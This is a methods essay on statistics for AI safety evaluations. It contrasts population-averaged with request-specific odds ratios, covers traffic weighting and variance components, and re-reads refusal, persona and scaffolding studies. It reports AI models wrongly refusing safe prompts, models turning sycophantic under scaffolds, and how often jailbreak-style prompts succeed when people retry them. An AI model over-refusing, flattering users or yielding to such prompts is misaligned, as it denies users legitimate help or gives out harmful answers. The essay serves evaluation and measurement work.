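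*RefusalBench* (2026), a study of refusals to biological research prompts, puts the variance between prompts at 0.405, which gives a divisor of 1.07. Its regression compares Anthropic's models with other developers' models and clusters the standard errors by prompt. It gives the small share of variance between prompts (2.2%) as a reason not to use a mixed model. With so little variance, averaging over prompts barely changes the odds ratio, but the regression also averages over the individual models in each group, and the 0.405 doesn't include variation between those models.

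Requests vary more in the running example. If they are normally distributed on the logit scale, a standard deviation of about 1.5 reproduces the example's item variance of 0.04. The odds ratio of 1.7 between nurse and student came from their average rates, so it is a population-averaged estimate. On a single request, the odds ratio would be about 2.1, ignoring the combination effects.

The formula is less accurate when the intercepts aren't normally distributed. In the three-group example, the baseline logits have a variance of 4.65, so the formula gives a population-averaged odds ratio of 2.36, but the true value is 1.98. Refusal data often include many requests with refusal rates near 0% or 100%, so the formula is a rough guide, and it is better to average the rates directly where possible.

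### The toenail trial

A trial of two treatments for toenail infection is a standard example of a large gap between population-averaged and subject-specific estimates. Doctors recorded at several visits whether each patient's infection was severe. The textbook chapter *Marginal versus Random-effects Models* compares a GEE and a logistic mixed model (GLMM) for these data. Both models include a separate starting level and monthly trend for each treatment.

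| Coefficient | GLMM | GEE | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting level, treatment A | −1.63 | −0.72 | 2.26 |
| Starting level, treatment B | −1.75 | −0.65 | 2.69 |
| Monthly trend, treatment A | −0.40 | −0.14 | 2.87 |
| Monthly trend, treatment B | −0.57 | −0.25 | 2.22 |

Under treatment A, an individual patient's odds of a severe infection fall by 33% a month according to the GLMM, while the odds for the whole group fall by 13% a month according to the GEE. The patients' intercepts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.02. The approximation gives a divisor of 2.56, in the middle of the four observed ratios.

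The GLMM estimates in this trial also depended heavily on the numerical method. The figures above come from adaptive Gaussian quadrature, which computes the likelihood accurately but slowly. A faster approximation, penalized quasi-likelihood, gave a monthly trend of −0.29 for treatment A instead of −0.40, and a variance between patients of 4.7 instead of 16. A cruder version gave a trend of −0.17, close to the GEE estimate, and a variance of 2.5. A difference between a published GLMM estimate and a GEE estimate may therefore come from different estimands, approximation error, or both.

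### Averaging a mixed model's predictions

The choice of GEE or GLMM doesn't by itself settle which effect the analyst reports. A GLMM describes the whole distribution of compliance rates, so it can also provide population averages. The calculation takes five steps:

1. Fit the GLMM.
2. Draw a large number of random effects from the fitted distribution, for example 10,000 requests.
3. Calculate each simulated request's compliance probability with and without the persona.
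4. Average the two sets of probabilities separately.
5. Compare the averages, as a difference in rates or as an odds ratio.

For the toenail data, this gave trends very similar to the GEE's, except perhaps in the first two months. The chapter suggests that the difference may be due to chance or to the 24% of patients who left the trial early, since the two methods make different assumptions about missing data.

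Setting the random effects to zero gives an estimate for a patient with a typical intercept, but people often mistakenly report it as the average. At the start of treatment A, such a patient has a 16% chance of a severe infection, while the GEE's estimate for the whole group is 33%. In the running example, a request with a random effect of zero has a compliance rate of about 13%, but the average rate is 20%.

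Some regressions combine features of both approaches. The beta-binomial regression that Luettgau and colleagues used for agent tasks treats success rates as random, but its coefficients describe the average rate. In the textbook chapter's example, an animal study of birth defects, the coefficient for dose was 5.20 in a beta-binomial regression and about 5.3 with GEE, but 6.45 in a GLMM. *Marginalized Multilevel Models and Likelihood Inference* (Heagerty and Zeger, 2000) develops multilevel models whose coefficients describe the population average. *Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2016) proposes a model with the same property that can also make predictions for individual units.

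### What is the subject in a crossed design?

In a crossed evaluation, the subject can be a request, a persona, or a request-persona pair, and each choice gives a different odds ratio.

Suppose the testers in the running example try a more permissive system prompt that multiplies the odds of compliance by 4 for every pair of request and persona. On the logit scale, variances of about 2.9 for requests, 0.3 for personas and 0.5 for pairs roughly reproduce the running example's variance components. To find the other odds ratios, we apply the approximation to the variances the analyst averages over.

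| Held fixed | Averaged over | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---:|
| Request and persona | nothing | 4.0 |
| Request | personas | 3.4 |
| Persona | requests | 2.6 |
| Neither | requests and personas | 2.5 |

All four figures describe the same change in the model's behaviour. The persona-specific odds ratio is close to the fully averaged one because personas vary much less than requests. If a report gives only "the odds ratio from a mixed model", readers cannot tell which of these it is. When the condition under test is the persona, the analyst can hold the request fixed but not the request-persona pair, because changing the persona changes the pair.

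Regressions in published evaluations also average over some factors and hold others fixed. For example, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues fitted a logistic regression of refusals on persona, task, wording and model. The coefficient for asking the model to adopt a Black persona rather than the reference persona was 2.62, an odds ratio of about 14. This estimate holds the task, wording and model fixed but averages over the texts. That odds ratio would raise a refusal rate from 0.1% to 1.4%, or from 10% to 60%, so the coefficient alone doesn't show how many more refusals users would see.

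The labels "marginal" and "conditional" are therefore relative, as tpmorris argues in *marginal and conditional are relative*, using clinical trials as an example. An average over several British trials is still conditional on the country. Similarly, an average over all 100 requests and ten personas is still conditional on one model, one temperature and the English language.

The two interpretations are easy to confuse in writing. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) reports how often clinicians suspected that patient descriptions were written by AI. It uses GEE to estimate the effect for a randomly selected clinician, and finds that its full method reduces the odds of suspicion by a factor of 20 compared with a basic prompt. It then describes this as the reduction for "the same clinician on average", which is the subject-specific interpretation. The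 mistake matters little here because the correlation between one clinician's judgements was only about 0.08.

### The dispute among biostatisticians

Biostatisticians have argued for decades about which of the two odds ratios is more meaningful. Lee and Nelder (2004), in *Conditional and Marginal Models*, regard the conditional model as fundamental because analysts can derive population averages from it. They consider the supposed conflict meaningless, since it mostly comes from comparing unlike quantities and from arbitrary constraints on the random effects. The three-group table supports part of this view. We can calculate the 1.98 from the three baseline rates and the factor of 4, but we cannot recover the 4 from 34% and 50.6% alone.

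Remiro-Azócar and colleagues show that the population-averaged odds ratio also depends on the full distribution of anything that affects the outcome, even if the treatment works equally well for everyone. For example, changing the proportions of severe, borderline and mild requests can change the population-averaged odds ratio while the persona still multiplies the odds by 4 on each request.

| Severe / borderline / mild | Average without persona | Average with persona | Difference | Population-averaged odds ratio |
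|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% / 80% / 10% | 24.2% | 50.2% | 26.0 points | 3.15 |
| 90% / 5% / 5% | 6.8% | 14.0% | 7.2 points | 2.23 |
| Equal thirds | 34.0% | 50.6% | 16.6 points | 1.98 |
| 50% / 0% / 50% | 41.0% | 50.8% | 9.8 points | 1.49 |

Two teams could therefore report different odds ratios for the same persona and model just because one wrote more borderline requests. Reporting differences in rates instead doesn't solve this, since they vary from 7 to 26 points. Only the request-specific odds ratio stays the same, and that is because the example assumes it does. Real personas probably affect medical requests and lock-picking requests differently, in which case the average request-specific odds ratio also depends on the mix.

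In his slides *Will the real subject-specific odds ratio please stand up?*, the statistician Thomas Lumley mocks the idea that the subject-specific odds ratio is the real one. His example is a trial of an anti-smoking programme that measures each person three times. An analyst adds a random intercept for each person, and the odds ratio moves further from 1. The analyst then learns that the programme used group discussions, and later that doctors led the groups. Adding an intercept for groups and then another for doctors makes the odds ratio larger each time. With each addition, the earlier subject-specific odds ratio looks like an underestimate of the real effect, while the population-averaged odds ratio stays the same. The odds ratios in the system prompt table also grow, from 2.5 to 3.4 to 4.0, as the analyst holds more fixed.

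Hubbard, Ahern and colleagues (2010), in *To GEE or Not to GEE*, object to what a mixed model assumes. Their example is a study of whether people walk less in neighbourhoods with more crime. A mixed model gives each neighbourhood an unobserved random effect. Many different combinations of random effects and individual responses would produce exactly the same data, so a larger sample can't show which combination is right.

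The problem is worst when the condition never varies within a unit. Each neighbourhood has one crime rate at the time of the study, so nobody observes the same neighbourhood at both a high and a low crime rate. The "within-neighbourhood" odds ratio comes from comparing different neighbourhoods and assuming a distribution, usually normal, for their random effects.

The study of delusional users partly has this problem. Aquilina and colleagues included a random intercept for each conversation, but a user either has a delusion throughout a conversation or doesn't. The odds ratio for a delusion compares a conversation with the delusion to the same conversation without it. No conversation was observed both ways, so the size of the odds ratio depends partly on the assumed distribution of conversation effects. The persona intercepts cause less difficulty because every persona appears both with and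 without the delusion.

Hubbard and colleagues also argue that a population-averaged regression remains useful when it is misspecified. If the true relationship is curved and the analyst fits a straight line, GEE still estimates the line that best fits the whole population. A misspecified mixed model doesn't estimate anything so clearly defined. In their simulation, each unit's random effect had more influence at higher values of the predictor, but the mixed model included only random intercepts. Its estimates bore little relation to the true population average, and averaging its predictions also gave a biased result. But they accept that some scientific questions are about unobserved effects, and that researchers who ask them have to make assumptions about those effects.

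Statisticians disagree about how much a wrong assumption about the random effects matters. Heagerty and Zeger warn that subject-specific coefficients can be highly sensitive to such assumptions. McCulloch and Neuhaus (2011), in *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution*, argue that getting the shape wrong may not matter. These positions are partly compatible, because the simulation by Hubbard and colleagues used the wrong shape and also left out variation in the predictor's effect between units, much like the missing random slope in the nurse example. An analyst who includes that slope avoids much of the problem, whatever the shape of the distribution.

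### Can repeats test the assumption?

Crossed evaluations avoid the neighbourhood problem because testers can put the same request to the model with and without a persona. If the odds ratio is the same for every request, one response in each condition is enough to estimate the subject-specific odds ratio without assuming any distribution. Conditional logistic regression does this using only the requests whose two responses differ. If the three-group example contains 300 requests, the model complies, on average, with 66.2 of them only when the persona is present and with 16.6 only when it is absent. The ratio of these counts is 4, the correct subject-specific value.

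Repeats can also test whether the odds ratio is the same for every request. Doctors cannot run this test, because they cannot repeat a treatment on a patient in the same way. With one response per request, an average compliance rate of 20% could mean that every request has a rate of 20%, or that the model always complies with a fifth of requests and never with the rest. With 50 repeats, each request would get about 10 compliant responses in the first case, and either 50 or none in the second. *RAW* (2026), a study of how refusals affect whether users return, relies on the randomness of responses in deployed systems. It finds exact duplicates of the same prompt that were refused in one conversation and answered in another only because of how the model sampled its response.

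The objection about unobservable random effects is therefore much weaker for requests than for patients or neighbourhoods. Testers can plot the 100 observed rates and see whether a normal distribution is plausible. They can also estimate an odds ratio for each request, although the estimate is imprecise with 50 repeats per condition. If the model complies 10 times out of 50 without the persona and 25 times out of 50 with it, the odds ratio is 4, but the 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 9.7. With 500 repeats per condition and the same rates, the interval would run from 3.0 to 5.3.

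Repeats help least with very harmful requests, which are safety testers' main concern. If a persona raises compliance with such a request from 0.1% to 0.4%, the odds ratio is about 4, but there is a 78% chance that 50 repeats in each condition will produce no compliance. A mixed model's estimate for that request comes almost entirely from the other requests and the assumed distribution, and Hubbard and colleagues object to this reliance.

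Lumley's example leaves open where to stop adding random effects. For a language model, the exact input seems like a natural place, because repeats measure that input's compliance rate directly. But the rate also depends on the temperature. If the model's first token decides whether it complies, and only two tokens are possible, halving the temperature doubles every log-odds, so a request-specific odds ratio of 4 becomes 16. In the three-group example, the same change would move the population-averaged odds ratio only from 1.98 to 2.01. At temperature zero, apart from small hardware effects, the model always complies with a given input or always refuses it. The odds for each input are then zero or infinite, and only the population-averaged odds ratio is still useful. Testers who report a request-specific odds ratio should therefore state the temperature along with the factors they held fixed.

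Ten personas are too few to show whether persona effects are normally distributed, or whether one persona in 50 has a far larger effect than the rest, and running more repeats with the same ten doesn't help. An odds ratio for future personas, whether it averages over them or holds one fixed, therefore depends on an assumed distribution of effects, which can be tested only by sampling more personas.

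## Which safety question does each estimate answer?

A persona that multiplies the odds of compliance by 4 on every request may only double the odds when compliance is averaged over all requests. Testers should decide what they want to know before choosing between these figures, because a release decision, a discrimination audit and a search for jailbreaks need different estimates.

| What the testers want to know | What they should estimate |
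|---|---|
| How often will the model give harmful answers in use? | The average rate, weighted by real traffic |
| Does stating an identity change the answer to the same request? | The difference on each request, with its average and spread |
| Does some persona or wording unlock the behaviour? | The upper tail of the compliance rates |

The 20% compliance rate in the running example is an average weighted by the testers' list of requests and personas, not by traffic. The 10-point gap between nurse and student is an average difference on the same requests. Neither figure shows how high the rate can go with an unusual prompt.

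### Weighting by real traffic

A model's compliance rate in use is a weighted average:

R = Σ w(g) × r(g)

Here r(g) is the compliance rate for one group of prompts, such as those from students, and w(g) is that group's share of traffic. The 20% estimate uses a weight of one tenth for each of the ten personas. Most real users probably don't state an occupation, so suppose the testers also send the requests without a persona and estimate the weights from a sample of the product's logs.

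| Stated occupation | Compliance rate | Share of borderline requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 14% | 90% |
| Student | 20% | 6% |
| Nurse | 30% | 1% |
| The other eight, on average | 18.75% | 3% |

The weighted rate is 14.7%. The nurse persona has the highest rate in the table but adds only 0.3 points to the total.

Users with different occupations also ask about different things. Suppose 20 of the 100 requests concern medicines, and the model complies with the nurse on 70% of those and 20% of the other 80, for an average of 30%. If 80% of the borderline requests that real nurses send are about medicines, the model's compliance rate for nurses in use is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. The weights should therefore apply to combinations of request and persona, because separate weights for each factor would not reflect which requests each persona tends to send.

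Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. If medicines account for 80% of a product's borderline traffic, each of the 20 medicine requests gets a weight of 0.04 and each of the other 80 gets 0.0025. The effective number of requests is 1/Σw², or about 31, so the 100 requests are about as informative as 31 equally weighted ones. Testers who know the traffic in advance can avoid most of this loss by writing more medicine requests. Weights can't make up for a kind of request that the evaluation leaves out.

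An overall rate is often too coarse to show changes in how a model responds to rare but severe requests. Suppose a product handles 100 million messages a day and 0.01% of them are severe. If a new version raises compliance with severe requests from 2% to 7.5%, the number of dangerous answers rises from 200 to 750 a day, but the overall rate rises by only 0.00055 percentage points. A better method is to estimate a rate for each level of severity and multiply it by the expected number of requests at that level.

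*Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* is one of the few studies that explain their choice of estimand. The researchers used GEE because a claim about deployment concerns a randomly selected clinician, not one particular clinician. Their 100 clinicians suspected AI authorship in 77.8% of patient descriptions from a basic prompt and 14.7% of those from the full method.

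GEE suits the researchers' question because it averages over clinicians, as they wanted. But those rates also average over 11 language models, and anyone who deploys the method will probably use only one of them. With the full method, clinicians attributed none of GPT-5.4's descriptions to AI but 31% of Qwen2.5-32B's, so a user of Qwen2.5-32B needs the rate for that model.

### Why a list of personas is not a population of users

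Researchers usually choose personas to cover the traits they want to compare, which gives rare and common kinds of people the same weight. In *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, Nakajima (2026) had GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, adopt 16 personas in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate. The personas cover every combination of two age bands and three pairs of traits: agreeable or competitive, patient or impulsive, and risk-averse or risk-seeking. This design is good for comparing traits, but the 16 combinations are probably not equally common among real people. Nakajima limits the registered claims to these 16 prompts.

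The panel's average cooperation rate ranged from 35% to 51% across four versions of the game. Three of the four averages fell within a range that Nakajima had set in advance as a broad reference. But the eight personas with mostly cooperative traits had cooperation rates 51 to 72 percentage points higher than the other eight. If one half cooperates 73% of the time and the other 13%, the equal-weight average is 43%. A population in which 80% of the personas were the cooperative kind would average 61%, and one with 20% would average 25%.

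Nakajima also estimated how much of the variation lies between personas and how much lies between repeated games with the same persona. The median estimates of the share between personas were 63–71% under one prior and 47–53% under another. The prior matters because each persona played only six games per version. If both players cooperate in all six, the estimated cooperation rate for that persona is 90% under the first prior and 83% under the second. The second prior therefore moves the estimates for extreme personas closer to the middle and attributes more of the variation to chance. Both analyses show large differences between personas, but there is too little data to tell whether these differences account for most of the variation.

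A plausible average is also weak evidence of how the panel responds to a change. When Nakajima raised the chance of another round from 10% to 90%, cooperation rose by about 8 points under both wordings of the instructions. The 95% intervals ran from roughly −17 to +33 points, so the effect of the change remained almost unknown even though the panel had passed most of the checks on its averages.

Sampling personas from real people settles how to weight them, but it does not ensure that a model answers as those people would. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) based its personas on US participants in the World Values Survey, using up to eight attributes such as age, religion and income. Two open models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, answered 31 survey questions with and without these personas. Overall,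 the personas did not clearly bring the models' answers closer to the participants' answers, and often made them worse. Results barely changed for most questions, but errors were much larger for a few questions and some underrepresented groups.

This kind of realism matters when the model plays the person. With user personas, the model only has to respond to the user, so testers need prompts that resemble what such users write. Nurses may mention their job halfway through a conversation, or reveal it only through their vocabulary. Weighting the "I'm a nurse" line by the number of users who are nurses would be wrong if few of them introduce themselves that way.

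### The same request with and without an identity

A user who suspects unequal treatment wants to know whether the model would have answered the same request if the user had described themselves differently. Traffic weights are irrelevant to this question. Testers need to send each request with both self-descriptions and compare the two results for each request.

An audit that reports only the average difference can find equal treatment even when a persona noticeably changes the answers to many requests. In the earlier example, adding "I'm a nurse" changed compliance by 15 points in either direction on a typical request, but by zero on average. If these effects are roughly normal, the line raises compliance by more than 15 points on about one request in six.

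A report on unequal service should give these differences in percentage points, not as odds ratios. A persona that quadruples the odds on every request affects 30 out of 100 users when the baseline rate is 20%, but only five or six when it is 2%.

### The tail that neither average shows

Suppose the testers put one harmful request to a model in many wordings and under many user personas. Each combination of wording and persona is a prompt, and the model fails a prompt when it complies. The log-odds of failure are normally distributed across prompts, with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2.

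A typical prompt has log-odds of −4, so it fails 1/(1 + e⁴) = 1.8% of the time. The average failure rate is about 6.8%, because prompts above the middle raise the average much more than prompts below it can lower it. The 2.3% of prompts with log-odds above zero, two standard deviations above the mean, fail more than half the time and produce about 22% of all failures.

These prompts matter because people who want a harmful answer can keep trying. If someone tries ten randomly chosen prompts once each, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.068)¹⁰, or about 50%. The chance drops to about 30% if they send one randomly chosen prompt ten times, because most prompts rarely work even when repeated. Someone who has already found one of the 2.3% needs only one or two tries.

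The 2.3% depends heavily on the assumed normal distribution. Other distributions can have the same mean and standard deviation and nearly the same average failure rate, but a very different tail.

| Distribution of log-odds (mean −4, standard deviation 2) | Average failure rate | Prompts that fail more than half the time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normal | 6.8% | 2.3% |
| Uniform | 6.6% | 0% |
| Two clusters, with 5% of prompts in the higher one | 6.0% | 5% |

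In the uniform case, the worst prompt fails 37% of the time. In the two-cluster case, 5% of prompts fail 99% of the time and the rest fail about 1% of the time, which may describe jailbreaks better. Given only the mean and standard deviation, the share of prompts that fail at least half the time could be anywhere from zero to 20%.

The assumed distribution matters even more further into the tail. Under a normal distribution, 0.10% of prompts fail more than 90% of the time, compared with 0.36% under a logistic distribution, which looks similar but has heavier tails.

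Even if the distribution is normal, testers still have to estimate its standard deviation. With 100 prompts, an estimate of 2 is compatible with true values that put between 1.1% and 4.3% of prompts above the halfway mark. With ten prompts, the range is 0.2% to 14%. Both ranges assume testers know the mean and have measured every prompt's log-odds exactly, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Counting the bad prompts directly avoids the assumption but takes many prompts. If 2.3% of prompts fail more than half the time, a random sample of 100 has a 10% chance of containing none of them. Finding none in 100 only shows, with 95% confidence, that the share of such prompts is below about 3%.

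Testers can also search for bad prompts deliberately, as red teams do. One success proves that a bad prompt exists, but the search doesn't show how common bad prompts are, because the testers didn't choose the prompts at random. Small edits are worth trying. In a version of Nakajima's game without personas, replacing and moving one passage of the instructions raised cooperation from 0 of 40 choices to 37 of 40. Cooperation in a game isn't a safety failure, but the example shows that a rate of zero under one wording can be a poor guide to the rate under another.

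### Safety under scaffolding

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows how these questions can have different answers in the same data. The study tested whether models remain as safe when used through a scaffold, a program that splits a task into several model calls. Six models answered four safety benchmarks directly and through three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model divides the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the answers. After exclusions, 60,112 scored responses remained.

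Under map-reduce, the share of safe responses fell from 75.9% to 68.6%, a loss of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). This is an average over the population of benchmark items. The change was −19.3 points on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, −8.3 on BBQ, which tests social bias, +0.2 on a sycophancy benchmark, and +6.7 on a set of refusal tests. The two benchmarks with losses also have the most items, so they have more weight in the pooled estimate. With equal weights, the loss would be 5.2 points. The share of safe responses might rise for a product whose users mostly send borderline requests.

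Even the gain on refusals depends on the mix of items. The test contains 375 prompts that the model should answer and 125 that it should refuse, so a model can improve its score by refusing less often overall. GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 57.1% of the safe prompts when asked directly and 37.1% under map-reduce, but Llama 4's refusals of unsafe prompts fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. Testers who worry mainly about dangerous answers should look at the 125 unsafe prompts separately.

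Gringras reports a difference in rates and an odds ratio of 0.64, describing the rates as marginal and the odds ratio as conditional. The two pooled rates give an odds ratio of 0.69. Most of this gap probably comes from noncollapsibility, because the regression holds the model and benchmark fixed and the design is almost fully crossed. The 0.64 still averages over items, whereas the originally planned mixed model, with a random intercept for each item, would have estimated an item-specific odds ratio. Replacing that model with a clustered regression therefore changed the estimand as well as the standard error.

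The sycophancy results show most clearly why a pooled estimate can mislead. These items test whether a model resists agreeing with the user's stated opinions. The pooled change under map-reduce was +0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8 on the same items.

| Model | Not sycophantic, direct | Not sycophantic, map-reduce | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 points |
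| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 points |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 points |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 points |

Answers to individual items also changed often. Across 2,473 pairs of responses from the same model to the same item, 336 answers became non-sycophantic under map-reduce and 330 became sycophantic, so about 27% changed for a net gain of 0.2 points. Some of these changes are due to chance, since there is only one response per item and condition. Larsen's study of repeated prompts found that 5–12% of them received more than one label even at temperature zero. A second direct run of the same items would have shown how many answers change without a scaffold.

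The narrow interval around the 7.3-point loss applies to other items like these, but only for the same six models. Individual models' results ranged from a 15.5-point loss to a slight gain. If we treat the six models as a sample and use a t distribution, the average change is −7.0 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to +0.6. There is therefore very strong evidence that map-reduce lowers the average score of these six models, but weaker evidence that it does so for models in general.

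Part of the loss may also be an artefact of multiple-choice questions. The parts that map-reduce sends out usually lack the answer options. When Gringras restored them on 200 items, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of their loss, and Llama 4 recovered none. In a separate comparison on 70 sycophancy items, the average score was 33.7% with multiple choice and 53.3% with open-ended answers. GPT-5.2 scored highest in one format and Opus 4.6 in the other. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so the gap doesn't purely reflect a change in behaviour. But real users seldom give a model lettered options, and reweighting multiple-choice results to match real traffic can't show how models would score with open-ended answers.

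Gringras also estimated how reliably one combined safety score would rank the models. The reliability coefficient, a measure from generalizability theory, was 0.251, where 1 means that the ranking would stay the same with other benchmarks and scaffolds. Its 95% interval ran from 0.000 to 0.879, so the combined score could be anywhere from useless to very good. The interval is this wide mostly because the calculation included only five models. The result gives a company no good reason to base a release decision on a combined score, though it doesn't prove that such a score is worthless.

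### Re-reading the false-refusal study

The false-refusal study by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested 16 older open models. Their average refusal rate was 14.68% for rating how offensive a text is, 5.64% for rating politeness, and 1.37% for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

These figures give every model the same weight. On the offensiveness task, two Llama 2 models refused 76.54% and 87.36% of the time, while the median model refused about 2% of the time. Without those two models, the average falls from 14.68% to 5.1%. The 14.68% is a correct average over the 16 models, but it doesn't predict how often users would see a refusal unless each model had the same number of users. The personas also have equal weights, and two of the 15 are transgender, a far larger share than in any country's population. That is reasonable in a study of unequal treatment, which needs enough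 data on each group.

Comparing prompts with and without a persona comes closer to answering the question about identity. Qwen1.5-32B never refused the offensiveness task without a persona but refused 17.27% of the time with one. But the persona in these prompts isn't the user, so the study can't show whether Muslim users, for example, would receive worse service.

The logistic regression instead compares personas with the model, task and wording held fixed. It has one coefficient per persona for all 16 models, which doesn't fit the results well because the models refused for different personas. The second- and third-generation Llama models refused mostly for the Black and White personas, while Qwen1.5-32B refused mostly for the transgender and non-binary ones. The coefficient of 2.62 for the Black persona combines these different patterns, and models that almost never refuse contribute little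 to it.

Qwen2.5-32B refused none of its 127,010 prompts, so the regression has no finite best estimate for its coefficient relative to Llama2-13B. Statisticians call this separation, and it also happens when a model always refuses a request. The reported coefficient of −19.34 implies odds of refusal about 250 million times lower, which is more precise than a dataset of this size could support, and is probably just where the software stopped. The standard error is also huge, so this is one of only two model coefficients that the study doesn't mark as significant, even though the model refused less than almost any other.

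The refusal count is more informative than the coefficient. If the 127,010 prompts were independent, observing no refusals would give a 95% upper limit of about 0.002% for the refusal rate (3/127,010). But the prompts are ten variations of each of 12,701 texts. If all ten responses to a text always agreed, the limit would be about 0.02%.

The repeated texts also affect the regression's confidence intervals. Each text appears in 160 of the roughly two million responses, because all 16 models received its ten variations, but the regression treats the responses as independent. The effect differs between comparisons:

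- **Tasks:** Each text belongs to one task, so the intervals are too narrow. With a correlation of only 0.05 between responses to the same text, the design effect is 1 + 159 × 0.05 = 8.95, and the correct standard error is about three times as large.
- **Models:** Every model received the same inputs, so differences between texts largely cancel. The intervals may be too wide.
- **Personas:** Most of the variation between texts cancels here too, but a particular text and persona may provoke refusals together. All 16 responses to that input share this effect. A correlation of 0.05 among them would increase the standard error by about a third.

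The large persona coefficients would remain significant after such a correction, but smaller ones might not. The coefficient for "man" relative to "atheist" is −0.06, and the study marks it as significant at the 1% level. If it only just passed that threshold, a one-third increase in its standard error would make it non-significant even at the 5% level.

### How many numbers to report

Absolute rates, within-item differences and the spread of those differences are worth reporting together. In the nurse example, the absolute rates and the average difference both suggest that the persona changes nothing, and only the spread shows otherwise. Reporting only an odds ratio of 1 would leave out both the baseline and the spread.

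The multi-agent scaffold, for example, had a pooled effect of −0.8 points, and Gringras classed it as equivalent to direct use because the 90% interval lay within a margin of 2 points set in advance. But the scaffold lowered scores on the social bias benchmark by 7.6 points and raised scores on the common misconceptions benchmark by 4.1. A developer who relied on the pooled result would conclude that the scaffold makes no practical difference, which is wrong for both benchmarks.

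One objection to reporting many headline numbers is that people will choose the ones that suit them. In the tail example, a developer could say that a typical prompt fails 1.8% of the time, a critic could say that ten attempts succeed half the time, and both would be right. Testing more numbers also produces more false positives. The scaffolding study compares 69 combinations of model, benchmark and scaffold with direct use, so tests at the 5% level would produce three or four significant results on average even if scaffolds had no effect.

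Measures of spread are also less reliable than averages. A tail percentage from ten personas would be mostly guesswork, but readers may trust it as much as a well-measured average if the two are reported side by side.

A reasonable compromise is to choose one headline estimate for each decision before testing and put the rest in a table. For a release decision, the headline would be the traffic-weighted rate for each level of severity. For an audit of unequal treatment, it would be the average within-request difference for each group, with the standard deviation beside it. For jailbreaks, testers should report a count, such as "2 of 100 prompts failed in more than half of 50 repeats", and explain how they chose the prompts. They can then add a percentage from a fitted curve, as long as they name the assumed distribution and show how the percentage changes under another one.

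## Where does the variation lie, and how should a budget be spent?

Whatever their headline estimate, testers have to decide how many requests, personas, wordings and repeats to use. The 5,000 responses in the running example give a standard error of 2.9 percentage points for the compliance rate. Other arrangements of 5,000 responses can reduce it to 2.0 points, or even 0.6. The best arrangement depends on where the variation lies, which testers can estimate with a small pilot study.

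### Generalizability theory

Educational researchers faced the same decision when choosing how many questions an exam should have and how many examiners should mark each answer. Cronbach and colleagues set out a solution, generalizability theory, in 1972. It splits measurement error into variance components for raters, test items, occasions and other sources. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes how researchers first estimate these components in a generalizability study (G study), then use them in a decision study (D study) to find a design with less error.

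For a complete table like the running example, the G study needs only averages and subtraction:

1. The five repeats of a combination differ only by chance. Their variance, averaged over the 1,000 combinations, estimates the residual component, 0.106.
2. Subtract the request's effect and the persona's effect from each combination's average. The remainders have a variance of about 0.031. A fifth of the residual, 0.021, is chance, which leaves 0.01 for the combinations.
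3. The 100 request averages have a variance of about 0.043. Combinations and chance contribute 0.01/10 + 0.106/50 = 0.003, which leaves 0.04 for requests.
4. The ten persona averages have a variance of about 0.0043. The same subtraction leaves 0.004 for personas.

A mixed model can also estimate the variance components, and it handles incomplete tables. For the D study, the testers put the components into the formula for the variance of the mean and recalculate it for other numbers of requests, personas and repeats.

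| Design | Requests | Personas | Repeats | Responses | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Current | 100 | 10 | 5 | 5,000 | 2.9 points |
| Ten times the repeats | 100 | 10 | 50 | 50,000 | 2.85 points |
| Twice the requests | 200 | 10 | 5 | 10,000 | 2.5 points |
| Twice the personas | 100 | 20 | 5 | 10,000 | 2.5 points |
| Unlimited requests | ∞ | 10 | 5 | ∞ | 2.0 points |
| Same budget, more requests | 500 | 10 | 1 | 5,000 | 2.2 points |
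| Same budget, more of both | 250 | 20 | 1 | 5,000 | 2.0 points |

The last design needs no more responses than the current one and is as precise as a design with ten personas and unlimited requests. For a fixed number of responses, the variance is smallest when requests and personas contribute equally to it. Here that means about ten requests for every persona, because the request variance component is ten times as large as the persona component.

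Writing and checking prompts often takes more effort than generating responses, though. Suppose a request and a persona take equally long to write, and the testers have time to write 110 texts. The best ratio is then the square root of 10, or about 3.2 requests per persona. With 84 requests, 26 personas and no repeats, the standard error is 2.6 points from only 2,184 responses.

Repeats are more useful when testers want a separate rate for each combination. A common measure of reliability is V/(V + σ²(residual)/n), where V is the variance between the true rates and n is the number of repeats per combination. A reliability of 0.8 requires n = 4 × σ²(residual)/V. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) recommends this rule for audits of the brands that models suggest. In the running example, V is 0.04 + 0.004 + 0.01 = 0.054, so the testers would need about eight repeats per combination. They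 would need only one to estimate the overall compliance rate.

### Judges, questions and wordings in three benchmarks

Messing (2026) applied this method to current evaluations in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. The regression treats items and wordings as random effects, and temperatures and models as fixed effects. The projections also account for the choice of judge (the language model that scores responses) by including the variation between judges.

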